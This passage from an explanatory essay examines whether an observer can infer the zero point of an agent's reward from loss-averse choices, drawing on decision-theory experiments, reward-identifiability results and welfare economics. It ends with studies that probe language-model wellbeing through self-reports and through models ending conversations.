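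Bunching requires the fewest assumptions about where the boundary is, so it is the most useful of these methods for finding an unknown one. It still requires a scale on which to look for a cluster of outcomes. The runners' times, for example, are in minutes, so a researcher can count how many people finish at each minute without knowing how much anyone values a minute.

The other designs also rely on a scale outside the agent, whether dollars, hours or microliters. The auction comes closest to not needing one, because the value of the object is unknown, but its prices are still in dollars. The estimated value is the difference between having the object and not having it, so adding the same constant to the bidder's reward in both cases would not change any bid.

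An observer who has to infer the reward itself has no such scale and, as explained earlier, can't get one from the choices of an agent with per-step loss aversion.

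## What else could produce the same choices

An indifference point that fits a boundary between gains and losses can usually be explained in other ways too. The observer may have assumed the wrong λ, or the agent may only behave as if it had a gain-loss function. In either case, the estimate of the offset can be precise but meaningless.

The examples use the observer's provisional scale, on which the boundary lies at z. The agent's reference point is 0 on its own scale unless stated otherwise, so the offset is c = −z. The gain-loss function is again two straight lines, but the observer no longer knows λ. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

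### An unknown loss-aversion coefficient

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. An observer who knew that λ = 2 could narrow the boundary down to 2 or 6. If λ is unknown and the boundary is no higher than 4, only the worst outcome is a loss, and the probability of 10 that makes the agent indifferent is

p = (4 + (λ − 1)z) / (10 + (λ − 1)z)

Here λ and z appear only in the product (λ − 1)z, the extra weight that loss aversion gives to the worst outcome. Every pair for which this product is 2 gives p = 0.5. The table shows four such pairs and what they predict for other choices.

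| λ | z | Sure 4, or 0 or 10 | Sure 3, or 0 or 10 | Sure 4, or 1.5 or 10 | Sure 4, or 0.5 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.368 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.294 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.294 | 0.368 |

Changing the sure amount to 3 doesn't help, because the worst outcome still has the same extra weight. Raising the losing outcome to 1.5 does help, because it stays a loss with the boundary at 2 but becomes a gain with the boundary at 1. It is also a gain with the boundary at 0.5, so this choice can't separate the last two rows.

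A smaller change distinguishes all four pairs. If the losing outcome rises to 0.5 and is still a loss under every pair, its extra weight falls by (λ − 1) × 0.5. The observer can calculate this fall from the new indifference point, then use it to find λ and then z. There is a similar trade-off when z is above 4. For example, λ = 2 with z = 6 and λ = 3 with z = 7 fit the first choice equally well.

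Borrowing λ from published experiments could put the boundary in the wrong place, because a λ of 2.25 would put it at 1.6 and a λ of 1.5 would put it at 4.

### Curvature and probability weighting

A curved value function or probability weighting can also make an agent demand better odds. If an agent's felt value of x is x^0.756 and nothing counts as a loss, it is indifferent at p = 0.5. An agent that values x linearly but weights a probability p as p^1.32 is indifferent there too, because it treats an even chance as a 40% chance.

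These two agents agree on every choice between a sure amount and a gamble for 0 or 10. To tell them apart, the observer can add the same amount to all the payoffs:

| Explanation | Sure 4, or 0 or 10 | Sure 3, or 0 or 10 | Sure 6, or 2 or 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, λ = 2, z = 2 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.400 |
| Curved value, x^0.756 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.450 |
| Probability weighting, p^1.32 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.500 |

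Adding 2 removes the only loss, so the loss-averse agent becomes risk-neutral. The agent with the curved function becomes a little less cautious, and the one that weights probabilities doesn't change. A real agent may combine all three traits, so a single shift is not enough and the observer has to trace how p varies over many shifts.

Small gambles also distinguish a kink from a smooth curve. Offered a sure 2 or a gamble that yields 1.9 or 2.1, the agent with a kink at 2 demands a two-thirds chance of getting 2.1. The agent with the smooth curve needs a chance only slightly above one half, because its curve is almost straight over such a short distance.

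Curvature also makes λ harder to define. *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory* (Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues, 2019) points out that a researcher who fits a formula has to assume either that the curves for gains and losses have the same shape or that λ applies at some chosen payoff size. For example, suppose a gain of x dollars has a felt value of x^0.6 and a loss of x dollars has a felt value of −2x^0.8. A loss of 1 dollar then counts twice as much as a gain of 1 dollar, but a loss of 100 dollars counts five times as much as a gain of 100. If we measure the same payoffs in cents, the coefficient in the formula drops from 2 to 0.8, although the person's preferences haven't changed.

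Balcombe and colleagues averaged over many payoff sizes instead of choosing one, and found that most of the Ghanaian farmers in their sample were mildly loss-averse, especially for larger payoffs. The problem is harder for an observer who is inferring rewards, because the unit of reward is arbitrary and there may be no natural range of sizes to average over.

### Noise in the choices

The tables above assume that the observer can measure p exactly. With softmax choices, the observer sees only how often the agent takes the gamble, which also depends on the temperature τ. In the familiar choice between a certain 0 and an even chance of −2 or +3, with the boundary at 0, an agent with λ = 2 and τ = 1 takes the gamble 38% of the time, and so does an agent with λ = 3 and τ = 3. If every payoff is 5 higher, λ no longer matters and the two agents take the gamble 62% and 54% of the time, so the observer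 can infer τ from these rates.

Even when τ is known, the differences in the tables can take a lot of data to detect. To distinguish an agent with λ = 2 and z = 2 from one with λ = 3 and z = 1, the observer could offer a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that gives 10 with a 31% chance and 1.5 otherwise. At τ = 1, the first agent takes the gamble 45% of the time and the second 53%. The observer needs about 540 choices to tell them apart with a 2% risk of error.

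For the small gamble around 2, the figure is about 25,000, because so little is at stake that the agent chooses almost at random. Small stakes are best for distinguishing a kink from curvature, but noise in the agent's choices hides their effect.

A parameter-recovery test is a sensible precaution before fitting a model to real behavior. Researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to their choices and check whether the fit recovers those parameters. If the simulated agents face only the first two choices in the λ table, the test would fail with any amount of data, because the fit could return any of the four pairs.

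### People who weigh gains more heavily than losses

Economists call people with a λ below 1 gain-seeking. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that experiments on reference points have given conflicting results partly because researchers assumed that nobody was gain-seeking. In each of their two experiments, they first estimated every participant's λ and then changed what participants could expect.

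In the first, 500 people at a university laboratory in San Diego said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were certain, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a person with λ = 2 works as if the uncertain rate were a sure 15 cents, and a person with λ = 0.5 as if it were 22.5 cents. The researchers could therefore estimate λ from how the spread between the possible rates affected the number of rows people chose.

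Next, the participants had an even chance of earning 20 cents a row and otherwise got a fixed sum, however much they had done. In the "low" condition the fixed sum was usually nothing, and in the "high" condition it was usually 20 dollars. Someone without a reference point should work equally hard in both. If expectations set the reference point, the theory predicts that one more row is worth the following amounts:

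| λ | Low condition | High condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents |

So the same change should make loss-averse people work more and gain-seeking people work less.

Of the 453 people whose choices the researchers could analyze, 71% had an estimated λ above 1 (loss-averse) and 29% had one below 1 (gain-seeking). This classification is uncertain because half of the individual estimates were statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. On average, people chose about 30% more work in the high condition. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, as predicted, but even the gain-seeking group worked slightly more, which contradicts the theory.

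The second experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn, shows more clearly how averages can mislead. Each person received one of two objects, such as a USB stick or a set of pens, and rated both. The researchers estimated λ from how strongly people favored the object they were given, and classified 76% as loss-averse and 24% as gain-seeking. Each person then got one of two new objects and could offer to exchange it. In the high condition, there was a 50% chance that the experimenters would exchange it anyway.

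A loss-averse person who expects to lose the object half the time should be more willing to give it up. The average effect was zero, with 38% of people choosing to exchange in each condition. But the fitted probability of exchanging fell by about 12 percentage points for people with λ = 1 and rose by about 10 for people with λ = 2. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that expectations play no role.

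The direction changed at a λ of about 1.5, although the theory puts the change at 1. The estimates of λ also rest on strong assumptions. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had to assume that everyone values the two objects in the same ratio, and to fix the smallest difference in liking that a person would report. Other values for this threshold fit the ratings about equally well but gave a very different spread of λ. The link with behavior is harder to dismiss, since a liking for pens in the first part can't explain what someone does with a thermos in the second.

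An observer who pools people with different values of λ can misplace the boundary in the same way. Suppose everyone's boundary is at 2, but three quarters of people have λ = 2 and the rest have λ = 0.5. Given a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 10, the first group is indifferent when the probability of 10 is 0.5, and the second when it is 0.333. An observer who assumed λ = 2 for everyone would infer from the average of 0.458 that the boundary is at about 1.1.

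To avoid this, the observer needs enough choices from each person to estimate λ individually, and those choices must come from the setting being studied. In the San Diego experiment, people's λ in choices between money gambles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their λ in decisions about work. The λ from gambles also didn't predict how people responded to the change in expectations.

### Inference and learning without a gain-loss function

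Denrell argued in *Psychological Review* in 2015 that someone who cares only about averages could still be cautious with gains and inclined to gamble with losses, as prospect theory predicts. According to his summary, *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory*, extreme observations are less reliable, so a person predicting an option's future payoffs should give them less weight.

Suppose a typical option pays 0 on average. One option has paid 4 and 6, and another has paid 0 and 10. Both have averaged 5, but the second record looks less reliable, so a sensible person expects that option's future payoffs to be closer to 0. They might predict 4.5 for the first option and 3 for the second, and pick the first. If the payoffs had been losses of the same sizes, the predictions would be −4.5 and −3, and the person would pick the more variable option.

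Denrell used data on company profits, restaurant reviews and academic citations to test whether such discounting is useful. In each case, an S-shaped weighting of past outcomes predicted later ones better than the alternatives he tried. This shows that the habit would help people predict outcomes, but not that it causes their choices. Many of the classic experiments stated all the probabilities, which left nothing to infer, so the explanation applies to them only if people carry the habit over from everyday life.

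An observer who looked for a reference point in the curvature of this person's choices would find one at 0, the typical payoff. Raising every payoff by c would raise the typical payoff by c too, so the offset would cancel. This person would also have no special dislike of an option that has paid −5 and +5, since its average equals the typical payoff. A strong aversion to such options would therefore suggest loss aversion, as would caution that persists when the observer states the probabilities.

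Unequal learning rates can imitate loss aversion even more closely. Suppose a Q-learning agent moves its estimate by a tenth of the prediction error when an outcome is better than expected, and by a fifth when it is worse. An agent that learns at a rate of one tenth and applies a gain-loss function with λ = 2 to its prediction errors updates in exactly the same way. The two agents have the same estimates at every step, so no sequence of choices can distinguish them.

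The observer can still distinguish either of them from per-step loss aversion around a fixed level by adding a constant to every payoff, because the learner's estimates soon adjust to include the constant.

### Mistakes about complicated options

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people show loss aversion without any risk of loss. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In a "lottery", they received the contents of one box picked at random. In a "mirror", they received the average of all 100 boxes, so there was no risk.

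To measure loss aversion, Oprea put a loss of 10 or 15 dollars in half of the boxes and a gain in the other half, and raised the gain until people preferred the boxes to a sure payment of 0. In the lotteries, the gains they demanded implied a λ between 1.5 and almost 2. Someone who demands a gain of 15 dollars against a loss of 10 has a λ of 1.5. In the mirror, the same demand means turning down sure payments of up to about 2.50 dollars.

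People still made similar demands in the mirrors, where apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries. Those whose choices in the mirrors departed further from average value, in the direction of prospect theory, also tended to depart further in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much apparent loss aversion is a mistake people make when an option is hard to evaluate.

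Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu disagreed in a 2025 working paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. They found that 75% of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the payment rules. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants had valued a clearly worse option above a better one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

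Confused participants add systematic error as well as random error. Participants answered by choosing a row in a list of amounts, and someone who picks a row at random will land near the middle on average. If the loss is 10 and the list of gains runs from 0 to 40, a random answer averages 20 and implies a λ of 2, but if the list stops at 20, a random answer averages 10 and implies a λ of 1.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responded that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among people who made no errors, the average mirror valuation still departed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts, and mirror valuations correlated with lottery valuations about as strongly as before. He added that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half by the last question.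 In a shorter reply to the blog, Oprea denied that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behavior that leaves the cause open.

The averages don't fully answer the criticism. A careless minority can shift an average without affecting the median, and Data Colada reports that even among people with no errors, 12% valued a worse option above a better one. Simpler experiments haven't settled the matter either. Wu offered people a choice between two options and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, while Vieider (2023), whose experiment Oprea cites, found that people made almost identical choices in both.

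Both sides accept that error can look like the preferences in prospect theory, so an observer could mistake one for the other. In the mirrors, the riskless versions of the gambles, participants had no losses to avoid, yet there was an apparent boundary where the numbers on the boxes changed from minus to plus. An observer who attributed this boundary to the participants' rewards would have recovered the zero point of the display instead. An observer can check for this error by offering the agent a riskless version of every gamble. If the agent refuses that version too, loss aversion is not needed to explain why it refused the gamble.

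### When the decision procedure is unknown

Each alternative explanation so far has been specific enough to test. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows nothing about the agent's planner, their term for the procedure that turns rewards into choices. The planner contains all of the agent's biases, and together with the reward it produces the agent's policy.

An observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly can split it into a planner and any reward at all, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the observed policy anyway. If the observer then tries to help the agent, whatever the observer does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward that fits the behavior.

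The usual response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The reward is always 0, and the planner follows the observed policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
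- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

This is because every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a few more lines to construct any of the three. A realistic explanation of a person has to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects them in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it is longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

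The third explanation is an example of a more general pattern. If we reverse the sign of any reward and change the planner so that it does for each reward what it used to do for the negative of that reward, behavior stays the same. The program hardly gets any longer, so the observer can't use simplicity to tell even whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a constant added to the reward as harmless because it doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers. The constant can matter when the planner is loss-averse, but then their result applies to it too. An observer can account for the same choices by adding the constant to the reward or by moving the planner's reference point in the opposite direction. The two descriptions are about equally long, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

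People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions didn't come from observing behavior alone. The two researchers call these "normative assumptions" and propose building them into the observer's method.

### Models that are almost right

In practice, observers assume a planner, and it is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of behavior is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They derive conditions that determine whether the common models tolerate an error, and argue that better psychology can reduce such errors but never remove them.

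Because λ and z trade off, assuming the wrong λ shifts the estimated boundary z, and the size of the shift can depend on the agent. If the true values are λ = 2 and z = 2, an observer who assumes λ = 2.1 will put the boundary at 1.82, close to the true value. If λ is actually 1.2 and z is still 2, an observer who assumes λ = 1.1 will put the boundary at 4. The error in λ is 0.1 in both cases, but when loss aversion is weak, the observer has to move the boundary much further to explain the same caution.

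An observer can sometimes tell from the data that the model is wrong. Suppose the observer assumes two straight lines with λ = 2, but the agent has the curved value function and no losses. The observer would infer a boundary of 2 from the choice with a sure 4, but about 1.7 from the choice with a sure 3. No boundary up to 4 fits both choices, so the observer would notice the error if the measurements were precise enough. The four pairs in the first table would pass this check.

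One proposed remedy is to start by assuming the agent is close to rational, apart from some noise, and then use the data to correct the model. Another is to learn the planner first, from tasks in which the observer knows the rewards, and then use that planner on tasks where the rewards are unknown. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn planners from data in 2019. For loss aversion, the second remedy also requires λ to stay the same from one kind of task to another, and the San Diego experiment suggests that it may not.

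An observer can also settle for a range of possible answers. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that maximizes its expected reward and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it. Even an observer who also sees the rewards may be unable to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes, because different beliefs about how the world works can fit the same observations. But the observer can sometimes prove that the agent won't take a particular action.

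The same approach works for the boundary. Suppose the observer trusts that λ is between 1.5 and 3 and that the boundary is no higher than 4. If the agent is indifferent between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, the boundary must be between 1 and 4. The observer can then predict that the agent will choose an even chance of 5 or 8 over a sure 6, because all three amounts are gains for any boundary in that range. But the choice between a sure 3.5 and an even chance of 1 or 6.5 remains unpredictable, because the agent takes the gamble if the boundary is at 1 and the sure 3.5 if it is at 4.

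## Whether the gain-loss boundary is the reward's own zero

Suppose an observer has located the boundary between gains and losses without error. To conclude that it is the zero of the agent's reward, the observer still needs an argument like this:

1. The agent's behavior changes at the level b.
2. It changes there because b is the agent's reference point.
3. An agent's reference point is the zero of its reward.
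4. So b is the zero of the agent's reward.

An observer can support the first two steps with enough well-chosen gambles and a few assumptions. The third step, from reference point to zero, is harder to defend. Of the three senses of "zero", the relevant one is the level at which an outcome is neither good nor bad for the agent. A conventional zero is chosen, so there is nothing to discover, and if "zero" just means the gain-loss boundary, the third step adds nothing to the second.

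The gain-loss function f again has slope 1 for gains and 2 for losses unless stated otherwise. Calculations without a named source are original to this section.

### Goals, expectations and targets

Suppose two marathon runners both aim to finish in 240 minutes. A visible goal can act as a reference point, as the bonus experiment suggested, and both runners push hard until they are sure of meeting the goal, then ease off. An observer therefore finds the same gain-loss boundary for both. But one runner has never run a marathon and would be glad to finish at all, while the other used to win races and set this goal only because of an injury. Relative to the goal, 245 minutes is a loss that the novice would still consider a good result, and 235 minutes is a gain that the former champion would still consider a poor one.

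The boundary for wages also depends on what the worker expected. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, an employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and gets 50,000 feels a loss, even if 50,000 is more than the employee has ever earned. Abeler, Falk and colleagues imagine two identical workers who both get a 5% raise. One expected 10% and the other expected nothing, and the first is presumably less satisfied. The boundary lies at a different wage for each worker, although the same wage buys both of them the same things.

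With an artificial agent, the boundary may be a number that the designer chose. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns a reward of 1 per can, and its designer makes every can short of 20 count double because 20 is a round number. Near the end of a shift, the robot can finish with 22 cans for certain or take an even chance of 18 or 27, and it takes the sure 22. If the designer raises the target to 30, every possible total is a loss and the robot gambles. Moving the boundary changes what the robot does, but a shift with 22 cans is as useful as it was before, and the reward in the robot's program still has its zero at no cans.

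*The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) discusses a similar case in people. Tax balances cluster at zero, which suggests that withholding tax from wages creates an arbitrary reference point there. Suppose someone's tax for the year is 10,000 dollars, regardless of how much their employer withholds. If the employer withholds 9,500, the person owes 500 and sees a loss, but if it withholds 10,500, the person gets 500 back and sees a gain.

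### The part of the value that no choice reveals

A defender of the inference might hope that more data would show whether an outcome at the boundary is good or bad. The two-part utility that economists use shows why it wouldn't. Let x be a worker's salary in thousands of dollars, and let a be the salary that would be neither good nor bad apart from any comparison with expectations. If the worker expects 60, the total value of the salary is

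U(x) = (x − a) + f(x − 60)

At the expected salary the second term is 0, so U(60) = 60 − a. Measured from there, the other salaries are worth

U(x) − U(60) = 2(x − 60)  if x ≥ 60

U(x) − U(60) = 3(x − 60)  if x < 60

This looks exactly like a gain-loss function with its kink at 60. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that this happens whenever intrinsic utility is linear. They note that the loss aversion visible in choices is then weaker than the loss aversion inside f. Here an observer would measure a λ of 1.5 instead of 2.

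The neutral salary a adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the worker's choices. An observer who knew every choice the worker would make between salaries and gambles over salaries could find the boundary at exactly 60, but could not tell from those choices whether 60 − a is positive or negative.

Letting the worker turn the job down doesn't settle the matter. If the worker refuses a salary of 40, the job at that salary is worse than staying at home, with whatever income and free time that brings. To get *a* from this choice, the observer has to assume that staying at home is neutral, which is the same kind of assumption as setting the reward of an anchor action to 0.

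### Making the zero true by definition

We could reply to all of this by defining reward as the input to the gain-loss function, measured from the reference point. The reference point then has a reward of 0, and the argument holds. The worker's reward is x − 60, and the second runner's goal has a reward of 0 however much that runner dislikes it. Economists make a similar choice when they set the gain-loss function itself to 0 at the reference point.

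This definition is sound and is enough to predict choices. An observer who knows that the worker's boundary is at 60 and that the measured λ is 1.5 can predict that the worker will refuse to trade a sure 60 for an even chance of 50 or 74, but will accept an even chance of 50 or 76. These predictions hold for every value of a. They also fit O'Donoghue and Sprenger's use of "preferences" for models of what people do rather than what they would like to do.

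Under this definition, however, the conclusion that b is the zero of the reward only repeats that b is the reference point. We can no longer infer from it whether the agent is better off with an outcome at b than with nothing, or whether an outcome just below b is worth avoiding for the agent's sake.

The reward also changes whenever the reference point does. If the employer warns the worker to expect 50, the reward for a salary of 50 rises from −10 to 0. An observer who kept using the old rewards would predict the wrong choices. For an agent whose reference point follows its past rewards, the reward for a given outcome would depend on the agent's history.

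The definition can also fail to reflect intrinsic utility where it matters most. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a person whose reference level of water is a quart below what survival requires. Gaining a quart would help this person much more than losing one would hurt, so the usual sign of loss aversion is missing around the reference level. Under the definition, the reward at that level is still 0, even though the person is dying of thirst.

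### Whether gains and losses count toward welfare

Economists disagree about a closely related question. To judge a policy that moves people's reference points, they have to decide whether the resulting feelings of gain and loss make people better or worse off.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger give arguments for and against counting gains and losses as part of people's welfare. If gains and losses bring real pleasure and pain, it seems natural to count them. But small changes in an experiment's procedure can lead people to treat the same outcome as a gain or as a loss, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with 1,000 and 2,000, and it is hard to believe that people's welfare depends on the wording. People may also misjudge how they will feel. If they adapt to a loss faster than they expect, their choices will make the loss look worse than it is.

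The psychological evidence is mixed. Reck and Seibold cite a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues in which loss aversion came from people expecting losses to hurt more than they did, but give more weight to later work by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues. The later researchers found that techniques for regulating emotion reduce loss aversion, and they linked loss aversion to activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. These findings are some evidence that the pain of losing is real, but weaker evidence that it is as large as people's choices imply.

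Reck and Seibold don't try to settle the question. They write it into the model as a switch, π:

welfare = intrinsic utility + π × gain-loss utility

With π = 1, the feelings count in full and people's choices reveal their welfare. With π = 0, the feelings are a bias that distorts choices. The table applies this formula to three workers who all expect a salary of 60 but have different neutral salaries a.

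| Neutral salary a, leaving expectations aside | Salary with zero welfare if π = 1 | Salary with zero welfare if π = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 75 | 67.5 | 75 |

All three workers make the same choices and have their boundary at 60. The debate over π matters a good deal for where the neutral level is, but under either answer, that level is at the boundary only if a is 60. At the boundary, the gain-loss part is zero, so whichever side is right, how good that outcome is depends only on its intrinsic utility.

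The gain-loss boundary would be the neutral level if gains and losses were all that mattered to a person. But this view oddly implies that a salary of 50 would be bad for a worker who expected 60, and that an employer could make it good by persuading the worker to expect 40. Kőszegi and Rabin reject the view because people who lose a mug may want to use it the next day, in addition to disliking the loss.

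### Same choices, different welfare

Choices can leave even more open than the neutral level. A kink may exist because losses weigh extra, or because people discount gains. Reck and Seibold point out that the two can produce identical behavior. Suppose two workers again expect 60. The first gets 1 from each extra thousand dollars and suffers an additional 1 for each thousand below 60. The second gets 2 from each extra thousand but loses 1 of it for each thousand above 60. If each worker's intrinsic utility starts from 0 at a salary of 0, their salaries are worth the following:

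| | Loss aversion | Gain discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of 50, expected 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Salary of 80, expected 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Salary of 50, expected 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Salary of 80, expected 70 | 80 | 150 |

The difference in value between the two salaries is 40 for both workers when they expect 60, and 50 for both when they expect 70. The workers also share the same difference for any other pair of salaries, so no choice between salaries or gambles distinguishes them. But if the feelings count, raising the expectation hurts a loss-averse worker who earns 50 and helps a gain-discounting worker who earns 80.

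Reck and Seibold regard gain discounting as an exotic possibility, and they cite measurements of how the brain responds to gains and losses as direct evidence against it. They may well be right about people, but an observer who has only an agent's behavior has no comparable evidence.

Reck and Seibold prove that if the gain-loss function is straight on each side of the reference point, moving the reference point changes welfare in the same direction whether the switch π is 0 or 1. They apply this result to Germany, where many workers retire exactly at the official "normal" age even when they have no financial reason to, and the cluster of retirements moves when the government changes that age.

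In the basic model, workers who retire before the normal age have more leisure than the norm but feel no extra gain from it, while those who retire after it have less and feel a loss. Raising the normal age lowers the amount of leisure that workers compare their own with. If the feeling of loss is real, they feel less of it. If it is a bias, it was making them retire too early by their own standards, and the change brings them closer to the age they would have chosen without it.

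Large payments for retiring later, by contrast, could be justified if the feeling is a bias, because they would correct a mistake, but not if it is real. Reck and Seibold reach similar conclusions in the version published in 2026, but now state the benefit of a higher normal retirement age for local increases.

The basic model would recommend setting the normal retirement age as high as possible, which Reck and Seibold treat as a reason for caution. If workers also compare their income with a reference level, raising the age can at some point become harmful. The German case also shows that the gain-loss boundary need not be the reward's own zero, because the government can move the boundary by changing a number in a law without making retirement at 65 good or bad in itself.

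### Looking for the neutral level directly

An observer could also ask which outcomes are good or bad for the agent, without using the gain-loss boundary. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *AI Wellbeing*. They report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones, and find that models tend to end the bad ones when they can. They don't infer this zero from a kink in the models' choices between gambles.

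*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave a model two transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They fitted a utility scale to the answers. Separately, they asked models to rate single conversations from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning neither happy nor unhappy. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, and the measures agreed better in larger models.

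Williams doubts that such tests detect anything that works like pleasure or pain. The same answers could come from a preference between conversations, a judgment about which one was more valuable, or a model playing the part of a cheerful assistant. A model might rate a conversation 4 because a cheerful assistant would give that rating.

Ending a conversation is less ambiguous evidence than a self-report because it is something the model does. But like turning down a job, it can show only that continuing ranks below stopping, and the observer still has to decide what stopping is worth.
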